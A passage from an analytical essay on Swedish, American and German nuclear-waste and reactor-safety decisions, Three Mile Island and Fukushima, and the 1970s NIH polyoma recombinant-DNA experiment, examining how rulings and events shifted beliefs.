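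Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would fill about 9,000 cylinders, and the repository would cover roughly one square kilometre. KBS assumed that the lead and titanium would last only 1,000 years, which it considered cautious. After that, groundwater would reach the glass, but flowing water would need 3,000 years to dissolve a layer one millimetre thick. Ingvar Wivstad, the project's head, said that at worst, people drinking from a well near the repository in 200,000 years would get a slightly higher dose of radiation.

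This plan explained in detail how the waste would be disposed of. To address where, KBS had drilled to about 500 metres in three areas, but it stressed that it was trying to show that Swedish bedrock was suitable in general, not to find a site for a real repository. Skånska Dagbladet, a newspaper close to the Centre Party, objected that talk of safety meant little until somebody named a place.

### The review

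The government sent KBS-1 to Swedish agencies and universities and to reviewers abroad. *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, an account by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, counts 23 foreign bodies among the reviewers. Both sides said the reviews supported them. The Social Democratic newspaper Arbetet wrote of almost unanimous approval, and the head of the power company Sydkraft said that some reviewers had even found the plan "over-safe". Johansson and Steen, whom the government had asked to summarise the replies, gave much more weight to the foreign critics, and the power companies accused them of leaving out the praise.

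The review mattered because the Stipulation Act was the only obstacle left for Ringhals 3, the first reactor in the queue. Johansson and Steen (1978) explained in *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* that the reactor already had approval under the older laws on atomic energy and radiation.

Some critics objected to how the industry had used its own research. The physicist Sten Lindeberg claimed that at least 13 of the project's first 66 technical reports pointed to serious problems that the main report left out. He also claimed that nearly all the important reviewers who approved of the plan had ties to the project. Geologists complained that others were using their data to draw conclusions they would not draw themselves, because geology explains the past and is poorly suited to forecasting.

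There was also an attempt to reconcile the experts. *Nuclear politics in Sweden* (1979), an article in the journal Environment, describes a review by Jan Rydberg and John Winchester as "scientific mediation". The review doesn't seem to have led the two men to agree. In the summer of 1978 Winchester wrote in a Swedish newspaper that the scientific evidence was insufficient, and less than three weeks later Rydberg wrote in the same paper that the buried waste would be no more harmful than drinking water.

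In April 1978 Fälldin said that the government could regard the condition as met only if all the experts agreed that KBS had found a completely safe solution, and that this would take a miracle by the autumn. The act did not require unanimity. Fälldin announced this stricter standard four months after the industry had submitted its answer, so his opponents had no reason to accept it.

### The missing piece of rock

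On 29 September 1978 the three parties reached a compromise. They refused permission for the Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 reactors, but accepted KBS's methods and conclusions on every point except one. The companies had not shown that Sweden had a large enough area of suitable rock. They would have to drill more holes, and the Nuclear Power Inspectorate, the safety regulator, would judge the results. The government promised to let the reactors start if the inspectorate was satisfied.

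Gösta Bohman, the Conservative leader, said the companies had now met 99% of the requirements. Norrby expected to finish drilling in three or four months, while the Centre Party spoke of several years. Palme called the decision "a camouflaged yes". Folkkampanjen claims that a Conservative and a Liberal politician had secretly settled the terms with Wivstad beforehand. The industry was obviously satisfied, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

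The compromise improved a vague condition by narrowing it to something that drilling could test. It also moved the ruling from a cabinet whose prime minister and energy minister both opposed nuclear power to an agency that had already reviewed KBS-1 and found no obstacle to starting the reactors.

Centre Party members across the country accused their leaders of giving in. Fälldin resigned on 5 October. Narbrough (1978), in *Nuclear power divides Swedish coalition*, reported that Fälldin's coalition partners had refused him a national referendum and that they were also quarrelling over money for another reactor. The Liberals formed a minority government on their own.

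### Seven geologists out of eight

The companies drilled over the winter at Sternö, near the south-east coast, and at Finnsjön, further north. The inspectorate had no geologists, so it appointed eight who were independent of the industry. In March 1979 they reported that the holes were too few and the data too poor to judge the rock. Seven of the eight rejected the sites. The companies hired two other geologists, who said the group had reported cracks that did not exist. They argued that even if the cracks were real, Sternö had room for the waste from two reactors over 30 years. The inspectorate's group replied that a fracture zone ran through the area and showed clearly in the drill cores.

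Two days before the group's first report became public, Bo Lindell had protested in a long letter. He led the national radiation protection institute, sat on the inspectorate's board and wanted the reactors to start. He feared that the geologists would be unable to vouch for the rock and that the board would then have to say no, so that a few boreholes would decide the fate of the whole programme. He argued that nobody would need the repository for decades, which left plenty of time to find a better solution. This was a sensible argument about energy policy, but he was objecting to the law, not showing that the companies had complied with it.

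On 27 March the board recommended that the reactors start. According to Anshelm, the majority argued that the geologists had misunderstood their task and criticised things outside it, that they had not disproved the claim that Sternö had room for a smaller repository, and that the rock mattered less than the government had assumed. Folkkampanjen quotes the board as writing that "the importance of the rock barrier must not be exaggerated" as long as the other barriers worked. It adds that nobody had drilled in the part of Sternö that the board approved, so nobody had found cracks there.

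The third reason has some merit, because rock was one of several barriers, and good glass, metal and clay might make up for mediocre rock. But the government had asked about the rock because it considered everything else settled. The second reason is much weaker. The act required reactor owners to show that a safe place existed, but the board counted it in their favor that critics had not ruled one out.

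Accounts differ on how many members voted no. Blomstrand cites one history that gives the number as one and another that gives it as two, and the newspaper Dagens Nyheter had expected three. Some of those who meant to vote no still wanted the reactors to start. They objected only to justifying the start by claiming that the companies had shown a completely safe solution.

### A referendum on something else

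The next day a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within a week the Social Democrats had dropped their opposition to a referendum. In June 1979 the Liberal government formally ruled that KBS-1 met the Stipulation Act, but parliament barred the new reactors from taking on fuel until after the vote. It took place on 23 March 1980, with three options:

| Option | Main backers | Proposal | Share of the vote |
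|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Run 12 reactors, then phase them out | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with public ownership and energy saving | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Start no more reactors and close the existing six within ten years | 38.7% |

Neither the ballot papers nor Line 2's advertisements mentioned waste, but the industry ministry had stated in writing that if Lines 1 and 2 won, it would take the result to mean that the KBS method satisfied the act. The sociologist Göran Sundqvist, whom Anshelm cites, thinks that few voters realised this. The geologist Karl Inge Åhäll later pointed out that if Line 3 had won, Sweden would have had an eighth as much waste, but its waste problem would officially have been worse because it would no longer have counted as solved.

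Folkkampanjen's *The Referendum* calls this manipulation. The ministry could reply that if the public voted for 12 reactors, the government had to find some lawful way to let them run. The honest way would have been to change the law, but the ministry instead treated the vote on reactors as a finding about waste.

### What replaced the act

A new law on nuclear activities replaced the Stipulation Act in 1984. According to *Model or Muddle?*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy, the new law's only requirement for final disposal was that the industry submit a research programme every three years for the government to accept. The last two reactors got permission to load fuel that June.

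By then the industry had abandoned much of the plan that the government had approved in 1979. Reprocessing was expensive, uranium was cheap, and the United States was discouraging reprocessing because it produces plutonium. KBS-3, the industry's third report, published in 1983, proposed burying the spent fuel without reprocessing it, in copper canisters that would still be surrounded by clay 500 metres down. Five years after ruling that the earlier method was completely safe, ministers were licensing reactors on the basis of KBS-3.

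The industry's waste company, SKB, chose a site near the Forsmark power station in 2009, mainly because the rock there had few large cracks, and applied for a licence in 2011. Researchers in Stockholm had published evidence that copper corrodes in water even without oxygen, contrary to SKB's assumptions, and the dispute helped to delay the application for years. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025. Almost fifty years after the Stipulation Act, no spent fuel has been buried, and the government's licence decision, *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet*, requires the regulator to approve an updated safety report before routine operation begins.

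Swedish ministers have also moved away from absolute standards. In February 2026 the government's *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* proposed that ministers deciding whether to allow a nuclear facility should ask whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Answering that still takes judgement, but both supporters and opponents could imagine the answer going against them.

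### The wording and the judge

The industry said it had met the law's condition, but its critics said the authorities had evaded it. The industry was right legally. Even Folkkampanjen accepts that the approval did not break the act, because the government had the final say on what counted as safe. The critics have the better case on the ordinary meaning of the words, at least about whether anyone had shown "where" the waste could be stored safely. Seven of the eight independent geologists the regulator consulted did not think anyone had demonstrated a safe place. It is harder to say whether KBS had shown "how", because no one had defined how safe the repository had to be.

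A clearer law might have set a maximum radiation dose for anyone living near the repository over a stated number of years, and specified how many boreholes were needed to show that a site was suitable. But the coalition could agree on "completely safe" only because each party could read it differently. Precise terms would have forced the parties to argue about the standard in October 1976, and the government might never have taken office.

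Better wording alone would not have been enough, because those judging the application also had a stake in the outcome. A refusal would have left finished reactors idle and exposed the state to compensation claims. The Conservative Per Unckel sat on the inspectorate's board and approved the KBS application, then ran the campaign for Line 1. During the campaign, he told voters that the waste problem was solved and that even Fälldin had largely conceded this.

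A ruling that people expect shouldn't change their minds much. Suppose a voter gave even odds that Sweden could store its waste safely, and thought the government was 95% likely to approve the plan if it could and 85% likely if it couldn't. Approval should have raised the voter's confidence in safe storage from 50% to only 53%, while a refusal should have lowered it to 25%. The geologists had less reason to favour one answer, so their report deserved more attention than the ruling that overrode it.

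### Who moved

The law did change how the industry acted. Newspapers that supported nuclear power, such as Sydsvenska Dagbladet, credited it with pushing the companies to develop a disposal method. Jörgen Thunell of Sydkraft disagreed, saying the earlier commission had laid the foundations and the law had done more harm than good. The law did concentrate money and experts on the problem for a year, and the repository now under construction grew out of that work.

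No party, official or expert appears to have publicly changed position because of the ruling. Norrby said KBS had confirmed what he had believed since the commission reported. The inspectorate reached the same conclusion after the drilling as before it. Fälldin said the geologists had proved him right about the rock and that the inspectorate was making energy policy. His energy minister, Olof Johansson, was still calling the waste solution "a bluff" in the referendum campaign. The Social Democrats changed their minds about holding a referendum because of the accident in Pennsylvania, not the ruling.

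Alva Myrdal, a leading Social Democrat and disarmament expert, was the most prominent person to break ranks, and she went against the ruling. Three days before the referendum, she announced that she would vote for Line 3, partly because, she said, nobody had solved the waste problem or found a place to put the waste. The former prime minister Tage Erlander called her decision incomprehensible and accused her of dismissing all scientific expertise.

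## Nuclear power in the United States: a repository date and a reactor accident

American regulators also made new reactors depend on confidence about waste disposal, as Sweden did in 1977, but they decided for themselves whether they had that confidence. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, rejected a petition from an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to halt licensing until the NRC had determined that safe disposal was possible. It added that it "would not continue to license reactors if it did not have reasonable confidence" in eventual safe disposal. In 1984 it backed this promise with a date for the first permanent repository. By then an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had already tested an official estimate of how often a reactor core would melt.

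### The repository date

In 1979 a federal appeals court reviewed the NRC's decision to let two plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, store more spent fuel. Their licences ran until 2007 and 2009, and the court told the NRC to consider whether there would be anywhere else to put the fuel by then. The NRC answered in 1984 with five "waste confidence" findings, and the second gave those same years as the time by which a repository would exist. The NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), which contains the current rule, also quotes the earlier versions:

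| Decision | When a repository would be available | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | "by the years 2007-2009" | 23 to 25 years |
| 1990 | "within the first quarter of the twenty-first century" | Up to 35 years |
| 2010 | "when necessary" | None stated |
| 2014 | No date or formula in the rule | None stated |

In 1984 the NRC called its decision "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years. The NRC (1990) lengthened the interval to ten years. It argued that naming a single year so far ahead would "misleadingly imply a degree of precision now unattainable".

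The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, was by then studying only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The NRC expected testing to take about ten years, the licence review three or four, and construction six, so the repository would open in about 2010. The NRC thought the department would know by about 2000 if the site was unsuitable, and could develop another by 2025. The state of Nevada and the consumer group Public Citizen objected that 25 years might not be enough to develop another site. Public Citizen wanted the NRC to assume that four sites would fail, which would put the opening no earlier than 2055. The NRC called this unrealistic and said Congress was committed to solving the problem.

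The critics were closer to the truth. No repository for commercial spent fuel had opened by 2009, and none had by the end of 2025. Politics did more than geology to stop the Yucca Mountain project. The department applied for a licence in 2008 and moved to withdraw the application in 2010.

The NRC, however, replaced each date well before it arrived, dropping 2007–2009 with 17 years to go and 2025 with about 15 to go. It therefore never had to explain why it was still licensing reactors after missing a current deadline.

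The NRC had promised to stop licensing if it lost confidence in eventual disposal, and delays to the expected repository were evidence about whether disposal would happen. It postponed the expected opening date in 1990 and removed the date in 2010, but both times it still found "reasonable assurance" that a repository would be available. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn more, and the NRC pointed out in 1990 that it had never determined that public safety required a repository by 2025. But it never said how long a delay would change its conclusion about eventual disposal.

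### The licences that depended on the finding

Federal law requires the NRC to examine a reactor's environmental effects, including those of its waste, before licensing it. The waste confidence findings covered storage after a reactor's licence expired, and eventual disposal, for all reactors at once, so opponents of a particular reactor could not reopen the question at its licensing hearing.

Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 version in court. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), writing for a three-judge panel in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, ruled for them. The NRC could skip studying the consequences of having no repository only if that outcome was "remote and speculative", and he found that "reasonable assurance" of getting one fell far short of this standard. He wrote that the NRC apparently had "no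 long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". He also found that it had not properly examined future leaks from spent-fuel pools or the consequences of a fire in one.

The judges wanted the NRC to work out what would happen if no repository ever opened. They did not order it to restore a date, and they declined to rule on whether political opposition made a repository unlikely, though they shared the challengers' scepticism. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council called the decision "a game changer" in the group's *Major Court Ruling Forces Nuclear Waste Disposal Review*.

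In August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing licences that depended on the finding. Haney (2012), in *Implementation of Commission Memorandum and Order CLI-12-16 Regarding Waste Confidence Decision*, listed the reactor applications that the staff were reviewing or expected soon:

- 11 licence renewals, covering 19 reactors
- 10 combined licences to build and run new reactors
- one early site permit
- one operating licence, for the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee

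Two renewals for fuel storage facilities were also waiting. Reviews and hearings continued, so the delay affected only the final step.

To satisfy the court, the NRC studied storage for 60 years, 160 years and indefinitely after a reactor's licensed life. It found mostly small environmental effects even if storage never ended, assuming regulation continued and someone replaced the casks about once a century. It still thought a repository would probably open within the 60 years, and cited the Department of Energy's plan for 2048, but it included neither the prediction nor the date in the rule. It ended scheduled reviews and said it would review the issue only after significant events.

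The rule took effect in October 2014. The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania received a 20-year extension that week, the first of the delayed renewals (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*). Opponents sued again, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the rule.

The lawsuit had therefore stopped final licences for two years, which no missed date had done. It also led the NRC to replace its prediction with a study covering every outcome, including the possibility that no repository would ever open. The study was better environmental analysis and answered the court's objection. It also meant that further delay to the repository would no longer threaten a licence.

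### California's condition without a date

In June 1976, days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure, California's legislature barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of high-level waste. The state's Energy Commission must confirm that approval, and the legislature can reject its finding. The law exempted plants already under way, such as Diablo Canyon.

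The California Energy Commission concluded in 1978 that the condition had not been met, and San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant that year. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that California had acted to avoid the economic risk of nuclear waste that had no disposal site, rather than to regulate radiation safety, which is a federal responsibility.

California's condition for allowing new reactors is still unmet in 2026 because no federal agency has approved a disposal method for commercial spent fuel. The law does not require an open repository, and a working one in Finland would not satisfy it without American approval. Anyone who wants a new reactor in California sooner has to persuade legislators to change the law, as backers of a 2025 bill to exempt small modular reactors tried to do.

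California did not need a date because its ban stays in force until a disposal method is approved. The NRC kept licensing reactors despite the delay, so only a date could have turned slow progress into a visible failure. But California's approach has a weakness as a test of beliefs, because the law blocks reactors whatever the reason for the delay. Fifty years without an approved method might mean that disposal is technically hard, or only that no state wants the repository. Supporters of nuclear power can therefore reasonably deny that the wait is evidence about the technology.

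### The estimate and the accident

In October 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team examined two plants in detail, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a core, estimated a probability for each and added them up. They put the total at about one core melt per 20,000 years of operation by a single reactor.

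On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that period was about 2%.

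How much a 2% event should change anyone's view depends on the alternatives they considered. If the true rate were ten times higher, at one melt per 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by March 1979 would have been about 20%, nine times the chance under the study's figure. A supporter who had been 90% sure of the study's figure, and gave the other 10% to the higher rate, should have dropped to even odds. A critic who began at even odds should have become 90% sure of the higher rate.

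With only one accident, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about one core melt in 80 reactor-years to one in 18,000. The study's figure falls just outside it. Even this may overstate the evidence against the study's figure, since people did the calculation because an accident had just happened. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, but their owners changed equipment and training after 1979, so the later record is not a reliable test of the earlier rate.

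A strict reader could also say that the accident did not count, because the study had estimated complete core melts and this one was partial. For several years nobody knew how bad the damage was. Engineers first lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982 and found a large empty space where the top of the core had been. Many early arguments about the accident therefore took place before anyone could say how closely it fitted the study's definition.

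The NRC had begun to back away from the study's overall risk figure before the accident. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer considered the overall figure reliable. The study's method held up better than the figure. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error when regulators were still concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, and Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. Tom Wellock, the NRC's official historian, found that reactor safety later improved largely because risk was better quantified, according to a *Book Review* of his book *Safe Enough?*.

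### How each side claimed the accident

Supporters emphasised that the reactor's containment building had held. A July 1979 newspaper advertisement presented the physicist Edward Teller as the only victim of Three Mile Island, because he had suffered a heart attack while answering anti-nuclear campaigners. People still make the same argument. The writer Brian Dunning says that "the safety systems worked as intended" and that the accident might have been seen as a success if *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had not come out 12 days earlier. He also says that no radioactive material escaped, but the plant released some radioactive gas. The evidence on health mostly supports him, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) reported that the accident killed nobody and that an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra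 cancers nearby over the next six years.

Opponents emphasised that a stuck valve and a confusing control panel had been enough to destroy a reactor. President Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, gave them some support. It concluded that, given the failings it had found in the industry and the NRC, such an accident was bound to happen eventually.

Both readings were partly right, because the accident was evidence on two questions. It suggested that cores melt more often than the study had estimated, and that containment is likely to hold when they do. An observer might have started with even odds on the two melt rates above, and even odds on whether containment fails in a tenth or half of core melts. One melt favours the higher melt rate by nine to one, but containment holding once favours the lower failure rate by only nine to five. Together, these should raise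 the observer's estimate of the yearly risk of a serious release by about a third. On these figures the accident was moderately bad news for nuclear power, and neither side had good reason to claim it as a victory.

Polls by CBS News and The New York Times found that approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979, after the accident. Policy changed too, and the NRC granted no full-power licence for more than a year. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats the accident as an example of the public successfully demanding regulation after an event. The accident is harder to blame for the end of new orders, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978.

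### Two readings of the same breakdown

The psychologist Scott Plous examined this kind of disagreement in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991). In his experiments, supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of a breakdown that did not end in catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, and opponents on the fact that the breakdown had happened. The two groups ended up further apart, with supporters more reassured and opponents more worried.

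Tetlock's experts mostly changed their beliefs too little when events went against them. Plous's readers, by contrast, readily changed theirs after an ambiguous event, but became more confident in what they already believed. If two people agree on how likely a breakdown is when a technology is safe and how likely it is when the technology is dangerous, the same breakdown should not make one of them more confident that it is safe and the other less.

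They may not agree on that, however, or on whom to believe. Levi and Holder surveyed 289 undergraduates at a college near a nuclear plant for *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1988). Supporters and opponents had equal factual knowledge of nuclear power, but supporters trusted information from government and industry more and had more confidence that officials were willing to protect the public. An official statement that the safeguards worked is stronger evidence for a reader who trusts officials, so part of the divergence between the two sides may be reasonable.

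Later work on the method also gives reason for caution, because people can report hardening their position when they have only kept it. In 1993 the psychologist Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty had read the same mixed evidence. Participants again said that their views had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after did not show the same shift.

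### Before and after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down, and this time large amounts of radioactive material escaped. The psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist had surveyed Swiss residents a few months earlier and questioned 463 of them again just after the accident. Average acceptance of nuclear power fell, as did trust in those responsible for it. People who had been more trusting than others before the accident generally still were. These averages could hide some committed supporters who became more confident, but overall the Swiss shifted against nuclear power instead of polarizing. A plausible reason is that Fukushima, unlike the breakdowns in Plous's accounts, left supporters with few working safeguards to cite.

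In the United States, poll results depended on the question and the timing. CBS News found that approval of building new plants fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% soon after the accident. Gallup asked more broadly whether people favoured using nuclear energy, and 57% did in early March 2011, just before the accident, and again a year later. In 2021, 57% of Americans rated the safety of nuclear plants as high and 19% as low, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*.

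Downer's *In the shadow of Tomioka* argues that the meltdowns could have refuted long-standing assurances that nuclear power was safe but did not, because defenders continued to maintain both that meltdowns would not happen and that nuclear accidents were tolerable anyway. Someone who holds both positions can give up the first after an accident without changing their mind about nuclear power. They may sincerely believe that accidents are both rare and bearable, but it means their support never depended on meltdowns not happening.

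Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and a trained physicist, told parliament in June 2011 that Fukushima had changed her attitude to nuclear energy. Her government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010. She said she had accepted the remaining risk because she was convinced that it would not materialise in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards, and now it had. Her party had also faced an important state election two weeks after the accident, which may explain why she suspended the extension so quickly. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

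## Genetic engineering: the 1970s polyoma virus experiment

In the late 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran an experiment to find out whether bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect animals. NIH published reassuring results in 1979, but by January 1980 its critics were citing the same work as evidence that the danger was greater than people had thought. The two sides drew opposite conclusions even though a planned experiment ought to leave less room for argument about what it tested than accidents like those at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

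### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genes from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy them. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, could copy the viral DNA. When the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan, he telephoned Berg to object. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg dropped the experiment.

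To cause the feared disease, bacteria carrying viral genes would have to escape from a laboratory and survive in someone's gut, or pass the genes to hardier bacteria that could. The viral DNA would then have to get into the person's own cells and start an infection or a tumour. Nobody knew how likely the later steps were.

In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and asked NIH to oversee research into the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls the postponement the first voluntary moratorium that scientists in any discipline had adopted in a new field. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that would be stricter for experiments that seemed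 more dangerous.

### Rules based on a guess

NIH turned this principle into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory security, from P1, which was close to ordinary good practice, to P4, the strictest. They also required weakened bacteria for some of the riskier work. Experiments with animal tumour viruses needed the tightest precautions. In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* described one of the first P4 laboratories, a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus. It had airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets that workers reached into through attached gloves. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their NIH grants.

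The precautions required for each experiment depended on an estimate of its danger, and the rules made those estimates hard to check. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". NIH's own test of a tumour virus needed a P4 laboratory, and in 1977 the first two P4 laboratories were still unfinished.

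The rules also did not specify what evidence would change them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thought the lack of a clear procedure for revising the rules may have caused more trouble than the strictness of the first version, because any proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them.

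### What the experiment tested

In 1976 NIH asked a committee of virologists to design the test. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, two NIH virologists, led the work. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and even a mild infection leaves antibodies in its blood, so the mice were likely to show it if the bacteria released any working virus. Polyoma also causes tumours in newborn hamsters and does not infect people.

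The researchers put the virus's DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and looked for signs of infection. They also tested purified DNA without the bacteria.

Everyone could see that if the bacteria infected the mice, the hazard would no longer be speculative and the case for strict rules would be much stronger. But there was no agreement on what a negative result would mean. NIH does not appear to have said in advance how many healthy mice would justify moving tumour virus work from P4 to a lower level, and the critics had not accepted the design. Some of them wanted far more than one experiment. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation*, an article in a radical science magazine, had called for five or ten years of slow research on limiting the hazards, arguing that the benefits would be worth just as much if they arrived in 25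 years instead of 20.

The first two papers appeared in the journal Science in March 1979. None of the mice that received the live bacteria became infected. Purified DNA from the virus could infect mice without any bacteria, as virologists had known for about twenty years. Some of the purified spliced DNA, containing two copies of the viral genes joined end to end, could also infect them, though much less readily than the virus itself. A third paper, in September, reported tumours in some hamsters injected with spliced DNA.

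### Reassuring or alarming

At a 1979 press conference on the findings, NIH announced that "this form of research is perfectly safe", according to a later Grist article by the environmental writer Donella Meadows. That claim went well beyond the data, which concerned one virus in one type of bacterium. The New York Times was more careful, reporting that the risks were considerably smaller than people had feared.

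The Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research (1980), a group of critics that included several prominent biologists, wrote to the health secretary that recent NIH experiments indicated "greater hazard than previously thought". It gave three reasons:

- Recombinant DNA could survive for four days in sewage and in the human gut.
- Polyoma DNA on its own could infect mice.
- The products of gene splicing could cause tumours in laboratory animals.

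For the second point, the letter cited a Nature article from a month earlier by Lee Simon and Barbara Rosenberg, a member of the group's executive committee. Its title was a question about whether recent experiments had assessed all the risks.

The first reason is a fair point about the precautions, because NIH was relying on weakened bacteria to die quickly outside the laboratory. But surviving for four days is only one step toward an infection, and the mice had received live bacteria directly without becoming infected. The second is weak evidence of a new hazard, because polyoma DNA could infect mice before anyone spliced it, and the experiment suggested that putting it into bacteria made it much less dangerous. The spliced DNA with two copies of the viral genes was a better example for the critics, since it showed that splicing did not always disable the virus.

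In August 1979 Martin and Rowe's group reported in *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* that viral DNA cut in certain places caused markedly more tumours in hamsters than intact DNA did. The cuts interrupted the gene for one viral protein, the large T antigen. Many people had assumed that a piece of a virus must be safer than the whole, so the result was a surprise, and the critics were right to take it seriously. But the researchers had injected purified DNA into very young hamsters. To matter outside the laboratory, the same DNA would have to get out of a living bacterium and into an animal's cells, and there was no sign of that in the mouse experiment.

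Meadows claimed that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. This is wrong, because *Science* published the hamster results and the Coalition cited them. Meadows also claimed that the bacteria themselves gave some animals tumours. This is doubtful, because the Coalition had the paper and strong reason to mention tumours caused by live bacteria, but it blamed only "gene-splice products".

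### A test designed by one side

A stronger criticism is that politics influenced the choice of bacteria. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, found a transcript of the 1976 planning meeting in an archive at MIT. In passages from her account reprinted by Grist, one participant warned that using known disease-causing bacteria would take them "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The committee wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment", and chose weakened bacteria.

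Wright was a party to the dispute as well as its historian. She had started the public argument over a planned laboratory at her own university in 1976, and her name was on the Coalition's letterhead in 1980. A few quotations chosen by a critic can't show how the whole committee reasoned. Still, these quotations are troubling because they show that some of the people designing the test knew a harsher version would be more informative and worried about what would happen if it came out badly.

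How much this matters depends on how likely the experiment was to detect a real danger with weakened bacteria. Suppose an observer gave a 20% chance that gut bacteria carrying tumour virus genes could infect an animal. If they could, the experiment might have had an 80% chance of detecting it with a hardy strain, but only 30% with a weakened one. Ignoring false alarms, finding no infection should have lowered the observer's estimate to about 5% with the hardy strain, but only to about 15% with the weakened one.

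NIH had a reasonable defence for testing weakened bacteria. Its rules required them for much of the riskier work, so they were the bacteria most likely to escape from a laboratory with viral genes inside them. The experiment was a good test of whether the existing precautions worked, but not of whether scientists could safely do without them, which was the question when NIH came to relax the rules. The tests the Coalition asked for would have addressed that question more directly. They would have used wild strains of *E. coli*, which survive better in the gut, and anaerobic bacteria, which greatly outnumber *E. coli* there.

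Some biologists thought that other evidence had already shown the risk to be low. In February 1977, before the experiment had produced any results, The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* argued that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species can cause disease, and that newly introduced bacteria rarely establish themselves in the gut. It gave the example of an early-twentieth-century scientist who tried and failed to replace people's gut bacteria by feeding them yogurt. Volunteers in Britain had also swallowed K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, and it had disappeared within days. Readers who found this convincing already expected the mice to stay healthy, so they had little to learn from the experiment.

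Critics distrusted the whole process for a similar reason. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) complained that NIH had filled its rule-writing panel mostly with scientists who used the technique or planned to. They preferred the approach taken in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council had suspended the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT and set up a review board of residents with no professional interest in it. The members, who included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and two physicians, heard 75 hours of testimony, then allowed the research under stricter conditions than NIH's. According to Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board, some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would hold up in practice.

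In 1976, a board like this could have asked both sides which bacteria to use and what they would conclude from each result, and written down the answers. It could not have designed a virology experiment.

### The rules were already loosening

Most of the people who changed their minds did so before the experiment was finished.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1977 | Senator Edward Kennedy withdraws support for his own bill to regulate the research |
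| January 1978 | Virologists meeting at Ascot, in England, advise that viral DNA in K-12 is generally less dangerous than the virus itself |
| December 1978 | NIH issues its first major relaxation of the rules |
| March 1979 | Science publishes the mouse results |
| September 1979 | Science publishes the hamster results |
| January 1980 | NIH moves most work with K-12 to the lowest level of security |

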